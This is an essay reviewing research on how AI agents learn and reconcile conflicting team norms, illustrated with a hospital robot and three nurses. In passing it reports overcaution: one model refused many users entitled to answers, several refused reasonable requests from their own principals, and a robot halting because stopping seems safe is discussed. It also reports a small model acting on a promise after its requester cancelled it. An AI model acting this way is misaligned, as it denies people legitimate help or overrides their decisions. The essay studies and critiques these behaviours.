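Claude Opus 5, the best model, did almost as well in unfamiliar buildings as in the café, so what it had learned was not tied to one floor plan. It finished without a violation in 51.3 per cent of episodes in the unfamiliar buildings, compared with 55.3 per cent in the café. But 43 per cent of the separate rules it wrote down were additions that the real rule neither stated nor implied.

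The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 turns and then levelled off, although the models kept incurring penalties. They learned little from watching others. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came to believe that agents must not come within six squares of anyone from another social group. It then saw other agents do so 173 times without a penalty, but gave up the belief only when it was penalised itself. *NormGym* penalises every breach, so one of those moves should have been enough to rule the belief out.

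People seem to learn differently. Fifty human participants each tried two rules, and most said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. They were reporting from memory, so their answers may not reflect what helped them. The human success rate of 88 per cent is not comparable with the models' scores because it counts only the best performance on each of 25 rules, from an average of four attempts per rule. Li and colleagues wanted to confirm that people could solve the tasks, not to measure average ability.

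Training a small model to choose permitted moves and judge other agents' moves raised its accuracy at judging them from 53 to 84 per cent. But in the full task, with rules it had not trained on, its success rate rose only from 0 to 13.7 per cent, and it still learned almost nothing from watching.

A robot that learns mainly from its own violations has to offend people to find out what offends them. In *NormGym*, the robot loses some points for each breach but gets an instant correction. On a ward, a breach may upset a patient, and a nurse who disapproves may say nothing.

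### What happens when the group has two norms

*NormGym* has one rule per community, but an earlier experiment included mixed groups. In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 watch simulated players in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. The players, also language models, followed a hidden policy such as "be selfish when making offers". After each round of games, GPT-4 rewrote its own policy to match what it had seen.

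When all the players followed the same policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one revision. This was an easy case because selfish players always offered nothing and altruistic ones always offered everything. The assistant learned more slowly when the players' language didn't fit their behaviour, such as when generous players were rude.

What the assistant learned also depended on the setting. After it learned to be selfish with dollars, Fränken and colleagues had it divide grams of medicine. Its offers then depended strongly on its starting disposition, which they had set to altruistic. Most people would probably prefer generosity with medicine, but the assistant hadn't learned this from the group, because it had never seen anyone share medicine.

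The mixed groups had 80 per cent selfish players and 20 per cent altruistic ones, the reverse, or equal numbers of each. With 80 per cent selfish players, the assistant became selfish in about 80 per cent of the 20 runs and altruistic in about 20 per cent. Fränken and colleagues describe this as learning the group's distribution of policies across runs. But the assistant adopted a single policy in each run, and a ward has only one robot. Although the assistant had watched the whole group, it was about as likely to adopt the minority's norm as if it had learned from one member picked at random.

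## What should an agent do when teammates' norms conflict?

A robot may know exactly what each nurse accepts and still have no option that is acceptable to all of them. Suppose it brings clean dressings to a patient's room and finds the door closed because a doctor is talking to the patient. It has four options, and three nurses judge them differently.

| Option | Mia | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
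| a: knock and go in | Accepts | Objects | Accepts |
| b: leave the dressings outside the door | Accepts | Accepts | Objects |
| c: take them back to the desk | Objects | Accepts | Accepts |
| d: stand still in the doorway | Objects | Objects | Objects |

Mia wants the patient to get the dressings on time, Omar doesn't want the robot to interrupt the doctor, and Ruth doesn't want it to leave supplies unattended. None of them wants the robot to block the door.

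Each nurse accepts two of the options, and any two nurses have one option in common. But no option suits all three, so the team has no permissible action, although STAR assumes there is one. A robot that consulted only two of the nurses would take the option they both accept, which the third rejects.

### Vetoes and majorities

If every nurse has a veto, the rule forbids all four options. A robot designed to stop whenever this happens, because doing nothing seems safe, would stand in the doorway, the only option that all three nurses reject.

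Vetoes are also more likely to rule out every option in larger teams. Suppose a robot has three options, and each person independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting each one. The chance that every option gets at least one veto is about 7 per cent with five people and about 68 per cent with twenty.

The best argument for a veto is that some mistakes can't be undone. If Ruth objects because a confused patient once swallowed something from the corridor floor, two colleagues who find the corridor convenient shouldn't be able to outvote her. A veto therefore makes more sense for a short list of dangerous actions than for everything a robot does.

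Majority rule permits a, b and c, each by two votes to one, and forbids d. It gives everyone an equal say and requires only yes/no answers. But it doesn't help the robot choose among the three permitted options, each of which offends somebody. If the robot always picks the most effective one, it may go into the room every time, and Omar will always be the one offended.

### Rank and involvement

The robot could instead follow whoever is in charge. If that is Ruth, it may knock or go back to the desk. Staff would know who was responsible for the robot's conduct and whom to ask for a change. However, Ruth may not know what her colleagues tolerate, and her rank doesn't make her the best judge of every subject. Her answer may also depend on whether the robot asks for her personal judgement or for a rule for the ward. She personally rejects b, but she might allow it as a rule because the other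 two accept it.

Another rule gives more weight to the people the action affects. Mia is looking after this patient, so suppose her view counts twice and the others' views count once, for a total weight of 4. Options a and b each get 3 of the 4, while c gets only 2, short of a majority. The extra weight seems fair, since Mia will have to deal with a late dressing. The patient has even more at stake, though the rule may not count people outside the team.

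The weights are hard to set. If Mia's view counted three times, she could outvote both her colleagues, and the robot would simply be obeying her. Weighting by involvement also suits some objections better than others. Omar may be right that nobody should interrupt a doctor giving a patient bad news, even if he has no personal stake in the matter.

### The cost of offending and the cost of holding back

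None of these rules considers how strongly people object, or what happens if the robot holds back. A robot could add up both kinds of cost for each option x:

total cost(x) = H(x) + sum of K_i(x) over everyone who objects to x

H(x) is the harm done by holding back, which here means the dressings arrive late or not at all. K_i(x) is how bad it would be to offend person i. The numbers below are invented.

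| Option | Cost of holding back | Cost of offending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: knock and go in | 0 | Omar 6 | 6 |
| b: leave them outside | 1 | Ruth 9 | 10 |
| c: take them back | 4 | Mia 3 | 7 |
| d: stand still | 5 | All three, 2 each | 11 |

The robot should knock. If Omar's objection rose to 12 because the conversation behind the door was especially delicate, the robot should go back to the desk. If the patient urgently needed the dressings, taking them back would be worse, and knocking might again be best. The method's main advantage is that it can respond to such differences and treats doing nothing as an option with its own drawbacks.

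It has the same weakness as training an AI for the worst-off group: people's feedback doesn't show how to compare one person's costs with another's. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on AI systems that help groups agree, warns that such methods also reward people who exaggerate. If Omar claimed a cost of 12 when his true cost was 6, he would get his way.

### Taking turns

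The robot could also rotate between a, b and c. Over 30 deliveries, it would offend each nurse 10 times, whereas always knocking would offend Omar 30 times. Taking turns shares the burden without anyone having to measure it. But the costs in the table add up to 23 for each round of three deliveries, compared with 18 if the robot always knocked.

Taking turns would also make the robot harder for staff to predict, and it suits matters of taste better than matters of principle. If Ruth thinks unattended supplies are dangerous, she won't be satisfied with a robot that leaves them in the corridor only every third time.

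### Asking

If the robot asks, the nurses may suggest an option it hadn't considered. It could message the desk to have someone collect the dressings, or the nurses might agree that it should knock unless the doctor has put a sign on the door. The sign would help if Omar objects only to interrupting certain conversations, because it would separate those from the rest.

Asking also takes time and effort. A robot waiting at the door for an answer is standing still, which everyone dislikes, so it should ask in advance where it can. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, points out that AI mediators work quickly but don't reduce the effort for participants, who must still read, write and return as the discussion develops.

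Whether a question is worth asking depends on how often the answer will be useful. Suppose the robot knows that Omar objects to knocking but isn't sure how much. There is a 70 per cent chance that the cost is 6 and a 30 per cent chance that it is 12, so the expected cost of knocking is 7.8. Without asking, the robot should go back to the desk, at a cost of 7. If it asks, it can knock when the cost is 6 and go back when it is 12, for an expected cost of

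0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.3

Omar's answer saves only 0.7 on one delivery, which probably doesn't justify interrupting him. But if the same situation comes up 20 times and his answer still holds, it saves 14.

### What current assistants do

Shared assistants in workplace software already face such conflicts. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test called Muses-Bench and ran 26 language models through three kinds of scenario.

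- Conflicting instructions: several users make requests at once, and the model must accept those from the users with the most authority. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to a project that an engineer wants to continue. One score measures whether the model selects the right requests, and another whether it carries them out correctly.
- Access control: the model guards confidential information, such as salaries, and must serve authorised users while refusing others, some of whom lie about their authority.
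- Meetings: the model must collect people's availability and find a time that suits everyone who has to attend.

| Model | Selecting requests | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Serving authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
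| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

All scores are out of 100. GLM-5.3 had the highest average score but failed to arrange a valid meeting in a fifth of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret, partly because it refused to answer many people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of a conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

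Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86 to 62 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to resolve conflicts, but their control experiment suggests that part of the drop came from harder tasks. They gave four models the same tasks with only one user's request at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 87 per cent on tasks from the scenarios without conflict and only 67 per cent on those from the scenarios with conflict. Most of GPT-5.2's gap also remained, so the conflict scenarios seem to have contained harder tasks for these two models. The gap mostly disappeared for the two weaker models, so the conflict probably caused it.

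The meeting results are clearer evidence that dealing with several people is hard. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when a single organiser answered for everyone, even though the people and constraints were the same. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that memory systems for AI agents lose information needed to track who believes what in a group conversation. A robot that confuses Omar's objection with Ruth's can't apply any of the rules above except a head count.

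Muses-Bench specifies the correct rule in advance, so it tests whether models can obey a hierarchy, not whether they should. Yang and colleagues say they don't recommend a fixed hierarchy. They think authority should come from an inspectable policy based on things like ownership and consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. The people, records and conversations in the test were all synthetic.

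### Who can cancel a promise

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* that when an assistant has promised something to one member of a team, only that person, or someone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy, can cancel the promise. If an assistant has told Alice that it will book a room for her, her manager can't cancel the booking on the basis of rank alone.

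One study tested six models in 1,440 scripted workplace chats. In each chat, the assistant promised to do something for a colleague once a condition was met, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. Someone then usually tried to cancel the request. When another colleague tried to cancel it directly and the operator had set no policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83 per cent. The two models also failed to keep the promise in 31 and 17 per cent of runs, respectively, when nobody had cancelled, so obedience does not explain all of the dropped promises.

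Smaller models tended to make the opposite mistake. In 69 per cent of runs, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise even though the person it had promised had told it not to. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few messages later.

When the person cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67 per cent of runs. These models were mostly following whoever spoke last, which is a poor rule for a team. If our three nurses each messaged a robot that behaved this way, its choice might depend on whose message came last.

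A short written policy raised the share of cases gpt-6.1-sol handled correctly from 50 to 81 per cent. Under the policy, only the person who made a request, or someone they named, could cancel it, and the assistant had to check with the requester if anyone else tried to. gpt-6-luna reached only 49 per cent with the policy alone, but 83 per cent when it also kept a written record of its promises. The record alone was not enough, because without the policy the models often recorded cancellations from people who had no right to cancel.

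A company can avoid some of these conflicts by giving each assistant one owner, as in the group chats of the privacy test *MuPPET* (2026). But this only decides in advance whose side the assistant takes, and the assistant can still serve its owner badly. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models that acted for one person while talking to someone with different interests. Three of the models failed in more than half of cases, almost entirely because they refused reasonable requests from the person they were supposed to serve.

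### An AI mediator

So far, the robot has treated the nurses' disagreement as fixed, but the nurses could also try to settle it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

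The participants, usually in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but they never spoke to one another directly.

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predicted rankings to pick the best ones.
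4. The participants rank the drafts they receive and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements from the criticisms, and the participants vote again.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers set up 75 groups of six and asked one person in each to write a statement, with a generous bonus if the group preferred it. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and their statements were shorter. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

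The discussions also changed people's positions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 60 points. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the rise is roughly equivalent to that happening in one group out of five. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change.

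The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, after they had criticised the first versions. Still, the majority gained support more often than the minority did.

Critics question whether this counts as deliberation. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, objects that people who communicate only with a machine miss the friction through which they come to understand and respect each other. He notes that Tessler and colleagues didn't measure trust or respect between participants, and worries that the machine may create an illusion of consensus that people accept because they assume an AI is neutral. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related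 objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues address some of these objections in their paper, saying that a group statement can describe a range of views and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a remaining disagreement.

That reply is reasonable for politics but creates a problem for a robot. Mia, Omar and Ruth could all endorse a statement that the robot should deliver supplies promptly, keep them safe and respect private conversations. The statement would summarize their views fairly, but the robot would still not know whether to knock. To find out whether they had agreed on anything useful, someone would have to ask each of them which of the four options the statement allows.

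### When discussion changes the answer

A group's judgement after discussion can also differ from what its members thought beforehand. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 members. The juries awarded systematically higher punitive damages than the median amount their members had favoured before talking. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

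When mock jurors instead rated how severely to punish someone, discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower. *Deliberating about Dollars* also reports that discussion made the dollar awards more erratic. A ward whose nurses mildly dislike something might therefore come out of a meeting with a firm ban. Caution about robots may also be easier to argue for, since asking "What if a patient gets hurt?" is easier than defending a few saved minutes. Applying the jury results to nurses is speculative, because mock jurors are strangers who decide one case, while nurses have to live with their rule and can change it.

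A shift in opinion is only sometimes a distortion. If Omar stops objecting because he learns that late dressings cause infections, his new judgement is better informed. But his earlier judgement was a better guide to what he accepts if he stops only because Ruth is his supervisor. The robot would see the same change of answer in both cases.

Sometimes the team has no norm yet. Perhaps nobody on the ward had thought about how a robot should behave at a closed door until it asked. A public discussion can then create a norm by giving people the expectations that Bicchieri describes. Once the nurses have heard each other agree that the robot should knock, each has reason to believe the others think it should. Private answers don't have this effect unless someone shares the results, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with the men in Riyadh.

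Creating a norm may be what the team needs, but whoever drafts it has a lot of influence. In *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026), people who ran WhatsApp groups used Meta's AI assistant to write rules for them. Most gave it little information, and it produced much the same rules whatever the group was for, including that members must follow the administrators' instructions. One woman who ran a group for trading beauty products forgot to include the purchasing instructions from her existing rules. If an administrator posts such a draft unchanged, the group may gain a rule that no member asked for and lose one that it relied on.

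To learn which norms already exist, a robot should therefore ask each nurse privately before it suggests a rule or calls a meeting. It should keep those answers and ask again privately afterwards. If Omar's answers before and after the meeting both show that he objects to knocking, the ward has a new rule that its nurses still disagree about, and the robot should expect the question to come up again.

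## Whose norms should count, and are they the values an AI should learn?

So far, only the nurses have had a say in how the ward's robot behaves, because STAR learns the norms of a team. Asking more nurses would still leave out the patients whose names the robot reads aloud, the doctors it interrupts and the visitors it delays at the lift, since they aren't members of the team.

### Three choices that come before any learning

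Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers can't avoid making moral decisions by having an AI learn its ethics from society, as some hope to, because a society has no single ethical view to learn. Designers must make three choices, and the ethics the AI learns depend on those choices.

- Standing: whose views count?
- Measurement: how does the AI find out what those people think?
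- Aggregation: how does it combine their views into one?

A team that has one member teach its robot has already made all three choices. Only the teacher has standing, the robot measures her views by the buttons she presses, and the combined view gives hers a weight of 1 and everyone else's 0. These choices look harmless under STAR's consistency assumption, but that assumption covers only teammates, and the patients may have different views.

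Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. They benefit from going fast, while everyone else has to live with the extra pollution. What the car learns also depends on how it measures their values. Suppose the owner is an environmentalist who drives fast. If the car copies her driving, it will speed, but if it follows what she says about how she should drive, it will save energy. One could argue that either method finds her true view, so the designer who picks one is making a moral decision.

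The AI can't make these choices for itself, because someone has to set up the process it would use to make them. Baum compares this to women's suffrage. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. If a robot asks the nurses whether patients should have a say, its designers have already decided that this is up to the nurses.

### What a robot can't learn by watching

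Observation doesn't settle these choices either. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, notes that many sets of values can explain the same behaviour, and that it may be impossible to choose between them without controversial assumptions about how rational people are. A nurse who always does what best serves her values behaves the same as a nurse with the opposite values who always does what serves them worst. We dismiss the second explanation because we assume that people are fairly sensible, not because of anything we have seen. It is less clear how to explain why a nurse leaves the linen cupboard open, since she may not mind it or may keep forgetting to close it.

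People's behaviour also reveals their preferences only for situations they face, so a robot would learn little about emergencies. And people get used to what they are given, so a junior nurse who has stopped asking for better shifts may have given up on getting them, even if she looks content.

Even a perfect record of what everyone on the ward wants would not show whose wishes should count, or how much, because a description of what people want doesn't determine what ought to happen.

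### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In the 1950s, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that people sometimes take to mean groups can't combine their members' views fairly. He set four conditions for a rule that turns each person's ranking of three or more options into one group ranking.

- The rule works for any rankings that people might give.
- The group ranking covers every option and contains no cycles.
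- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how people rank those two, not on their views of other options.

The only rules that meet all four of Arrow's conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always become the group's. A robot with a single teacher therefore meets the conditions, so meeting them isn't enough to make a rule fair.

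The usual solution is to drop the last condition, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. This allows many rules, but they can give different results. In the paper's example, 23 people rank three options.

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 4 | C, A, B |
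| 2 | C, B, A |

With these rankings, the choice of voting rule determines the winner. Ordinary pooling applies Borda count, which puts C first with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. In head-to-head comparisons, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ranked pairs breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest win, A's over B, so B comes first.

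So Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out combining views fairly, but someone has to decide which of its conditions to give up. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to STAR's yes/no judgements. A robot can take a majority vote on each action without making anyone a dictator, although the votes may forbid every option. They may also contradict one another, as they do here.

| | Bedside talks are private | Robots must stay out of private talks | The robot must stay out of bedside talks |
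|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Third nurse | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each nurse is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

### Combining views or keeping them separate

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule for combining people's feedback openly, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' views into decisions. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks each set of chatbot answers, and a stated voting rule merges the rankings before anyone trains a reward model. The jurors would represent everyone the AI affects, and other people would speak for those who can't easily be asked, such as small children.

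They expect this to be fairer, to give more accurate answers to factual questions and to win wider acceptance. A good rule for combining ratings can also discourage exaggeration. Suppose three people think an answer deserves 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the developers take the average, the first person can lower the result from 5 to 4 by answering 0. If they take the median, the result stays at 6.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise presents alignment as finding fair principles for including people's different values. But those principles are fair only to the people they include. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, also doubt that such methods can justify what an AI does where reasonable people disagree about morality. They argue that crowdsourcing and RLHF don't provide good enough grounds for thinking a controversial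 answer is right, or the political legitimacy to give it anyway.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) would rather not combine views at all. She accepts that Arrow's conditions don't fully apply to RLHF, but concludes that no way of combining views is neutral. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful qualifications, a chatbot that adapts to each user could satisfy both groups without making anyone worse off.

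This works for chatbots because each user has a separate conversation, but the people on a ward share one robot. Gârbacea herself wants the same rules for everyone where an AI's behaviour affects other people, though she would let it adapt its style, tone and level of detail. Most social norms are about behaviour that affects other people. The robot could send Mia short messages and Omar long ones, but it would still need one policy on whether to knock on closed doors. Gârbacea suggests settling the common rules through open deliberation that people can contest, so her approach still needs a way to combine views.

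Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several AIs, just as a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up. For example, the day and night shifts might each have their own noise settings. But splitting a group can divide people unnecessarily, and AIs with different goals may come into conflict.

### Principles that people accept for different reasons

Gabriel argues that even if we discovered the correct moral theory, we probably couldn't convince everyone by evidence and argument. Building that theory into AI would then force it on people who reasonably disagree. He looks instead for principles that people with different outlooks could all accept, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. For example, two nurses might support the same privacy rule, one for religious reasons and the other because patients who feel exposed stop telling staff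 about their symptoms.

Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. A nurse who might turn out to be the sleeping patient would probably think harder about noise. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* builds on this proposal and adds that people find it easier to examine a principle than a large dataset of individual choices.

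In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling criticise two common aims for AI, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, as incomplete. In a talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel argued that neither aim adequately addresses the need to justify an AI's actions to the people they affect. He proposes focusing on fair processes instead. On a ward, this would mean the robot's conduct has to be justifiable to patients as well as nurses.

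The main weakness of shared principles is that they are often vague. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including privacy and fairness, but differed substantially on what those principles meant and how to apply them.

### Living together without shared values

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that a society has a shared goal for AI to discover. They argue that societies hold together despite deep disagreement because they have ways to resolve conflicts, such as norms, courts and legislatures. An AI should therefore learn what is appropriate in each community it works in.

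One definition identifies norms by their sanctions, meaning words or actions that express approval or disapproval. Under this definition, a behaviour is normative if people across a community customarily encourage it or discourage its opposite. A robot can therefore learn norms without knowing what anyone ultimately values. For example, it can learn that staff scold a robot for entering without knocking but not for beeping.

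Leibo and colleagues also point out that any decision about a shared AI will go against some people, and that society needs to keep those people engaged. If the ward decides that the robot should knock, Omar needs a way to reopen the question.

They say that no individual can change what is appropriate among strangers alone, but that friends and relatives can change it among themselves. A small team is somewhere in between. A teacher may therefore be changing the team's norms while she reports them.

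This approach can preserve injustice, because what people treat as appropriate may be wrong. Leibo and colleagues mention evidence that women are asked to do unrewarding tasks at work more often than men, and agree to do them more often. Suppose a robot has to ask someone to tidy a storeroom and learns from how staff react. It may learn to ask women first because they complain less.

To compare the approaches, suppose the nurses disagree about knocking but agree that the robot should serve a rude patient last.

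| Approach | Whether to knock | Whether to serve the rude patient last |
|---|---|---|
| Combine views fairly | A stated voting rule decides | Yes if only nurses vote, and probably even if the patient votes too |
| Learn each person's preferences | Can't decide, because the robot needs one policy | No, if common rules protect other people |
| Find shared principles | Narrows the options but may not decide | Probably no, since a nurse who might be that patient would object |
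| Follow local appropriateness | Follows established sanctions, if there are any | Yes, unless someone objects |

Principles protect the patient best, while voting best settles the question about the door. The two can be combined if people beyond the ward agree on limits and those affected vote on what those limits leave open. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest something similar in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, starting with firm limits on safety, law and privacy. Where people still disagree, the AI could present several positions, adapt to the user or hand the decision to the people concerned.

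Current models rarely recognise when they need to do this. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 invented prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement or missing information, and judged that only 13.7 per cent of the responses handled these problems properly. They present the result as an illustration, not a benchmark.

### How developers consult the public

Developers have started to ask the public what rules their models should follow. In constitutional AI, a language model uses a written list of principles to produce feedback for training a chatbot. Its inventors said they chose the first list in a fairly ad hoc way. Conitzer and colleagues point to a more principled approach, Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Ganguli and colleagues in which people vote on what goes in the list.

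OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. It reports that they largely agreed with the document and that it made changes where they didn't. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in such public feedback.

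A random sample of 1,000 people would estimate the size of a worldwide majority to within about 3 percentage points. But it would include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, too few to show what the group thinks. The public has some influence, but OpenAI still makes all three of Baum's choices: whom to ask, what to ask them and which disagreements should change the rules.

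*Bringing AI participation down to scale* criticises projects that answered an earlier OpenAI call for ways to gather public input. Most produced general principles, but it isn't obvious when an AI has upheld a principle or what it should do when two conflict. Staff and patients on a ward have an advantage because they can discuss the actual door rather than general principles.

### When one person's values include other people's

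All of these approaches treat each person's views as her own. But people who work closely together constantly imagine how the others will react. Mia may want the robot to knock softly mainly because she can picture Omar wincing. Part of what looks like her values is then her expectation of how Omar will react, and a robot that studied only her would have trouble separating the two. It might learn Mia's own values more easily by studying the whole team.

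Suppose each nurse's rating of an action gives equal weight to her own view and the average view of her two colleagues, which she knows accurately.

| | Own view | Colleagues' average view | Rating given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Omar | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Ruth | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

The robot can't tell from Mia's rating alone whether she is neutral, dislikes something her colleagues like, or likes something they dislike. If it has all three ratings and knows how the nurses form them, it can solve three equations for three unknowns, which are the nurses' own views. In practice, it would have to estimate how much weight nurses give their colleagues' views, and the nurses may misjudge those views, as the men in Riyadh did.

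If the aim is to learn the team's view, the same mixing makes a single teacher more useful. Mia's own view is 2, but because she anticipates her colleagues' views, she gives a rating of 5, which is much closer to the team's average view of 6.

However, mixing can make a vote less equal than it looks. Suppose Mia and Omar each give half the weight to Ruth's view because she is in charge, while Ruth considers only her own. If the robot averages their ratings, Ruth's view has two thirds of the influence and the others' views have one sixth each. To give all three an equal say, the robot would have to ask for their personal judgements separately from their perceived norms.

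### A united team can still be wrong

A team's norms can be wrong even if a teammate reports them perfectly. STAR's agent doesn't judge what its team permits. Alkoby and colleagues leave seriously harmful actions to the law, but many unfair actions are legal. If all five nurses agree that the robot should serve the rude patient last, any of them can teach it this norm accurately, but learning it well will make the robot more reliably unfair to that patient.

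A good argument for STAR's restraint is that a robot overruling its team would need some other source of moral views, most likely its developers, who would then be imposing their values on the ward. Hospitals also have managers, complaints procedures and professional codes to correct a team that behaves badly.

But Gabriel argues that when a practice is oppressive or harmful to human life, developers may need to build in limits even if most of a society approves of it. Otherwise, whoever governs a territory would have the right to decide how AI treats everyone there. The same reasoning applies to a ward, where patients depend on the staff and can't easily leave.

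Patients could have a say too. Bao and colleagues treat a group as a legitimate stakeholder if an AI's decisions materially affect its welfare, rights or responsibilities, and patients meet that test. But a vote might not help the rude patient, since the nurses could outvote him and other patients might be glad to get their supplies sooner. He needs a rule that the ward can't overturn by vote, such as serving patients in order of medical need.

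Some patients are too ill or confused to express a view, so someone has to speak for them. Baum calls this measurement by proxy, and notes that designers then have to choose a proxy and decide how to find out what the proxy thinks. If a nurse acts as the proxy, the team is again deciding for the patient.

### When the teacher's view becomes the norm

Teaching a robot may also change the norms it is supposed to learn. Suppose Ruth teaches it to go straight into patients' rooms, although most of her colleagues would rather it waited outside. They see it go in every day and nobody stops it, so they conclude that the rest of the staff accept this. When the robot later asks whether going in is acceptable, more of the staff say yes than would have before.

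Bicchieri's account of norms makes this plausible, because people follow norms partly on the basis of what they see others do and let pass. Leibo and colleagues' view that people repeat conventions because of precedent also supports it, since a robot can set the same precedent hundreds of times a week. Even a small weekly influence could add up. If the other nurses closed 2 per cent of the remaining gap between their view and Ruth's each week, an invented rate, they would close about 65 per cent of the original gap in a year. A survey at the end of the year would then find much more agreement, which could be mistaken for proof that Ruth had spoken for the team all along.

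The evidence for this loop is indirect. Male students' attitudes to drinking shifted towards a norm they had misperceived, so people sometimes adopt views their group doesn't hold. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study in which heavy use of language models was followed by a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. AI may therefore influence the opinions people express. She also warns that personalised systems could lock people into their current values, but presents this as a risk rather than a finding.

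None of this evidence comes from teams in which one member taught the robot. In such a team, colleagues might object early, or might not treat the robot's conduct as a guide to their own. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias an AI that learns from them. A teacher such as Ruth could change her team's values without meaning to.

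A hospital could test for this by randomly choosing one nurse on each of several wards to teach that ward's robot. Researchers would record everyone's private judgements before the robots arrived and again some months later. If the other nurses' judgements moved towards the ones their own ward's teacher held at the start, and not just towards the average across all the wards, the robots probably helped to spread their teachers' views.
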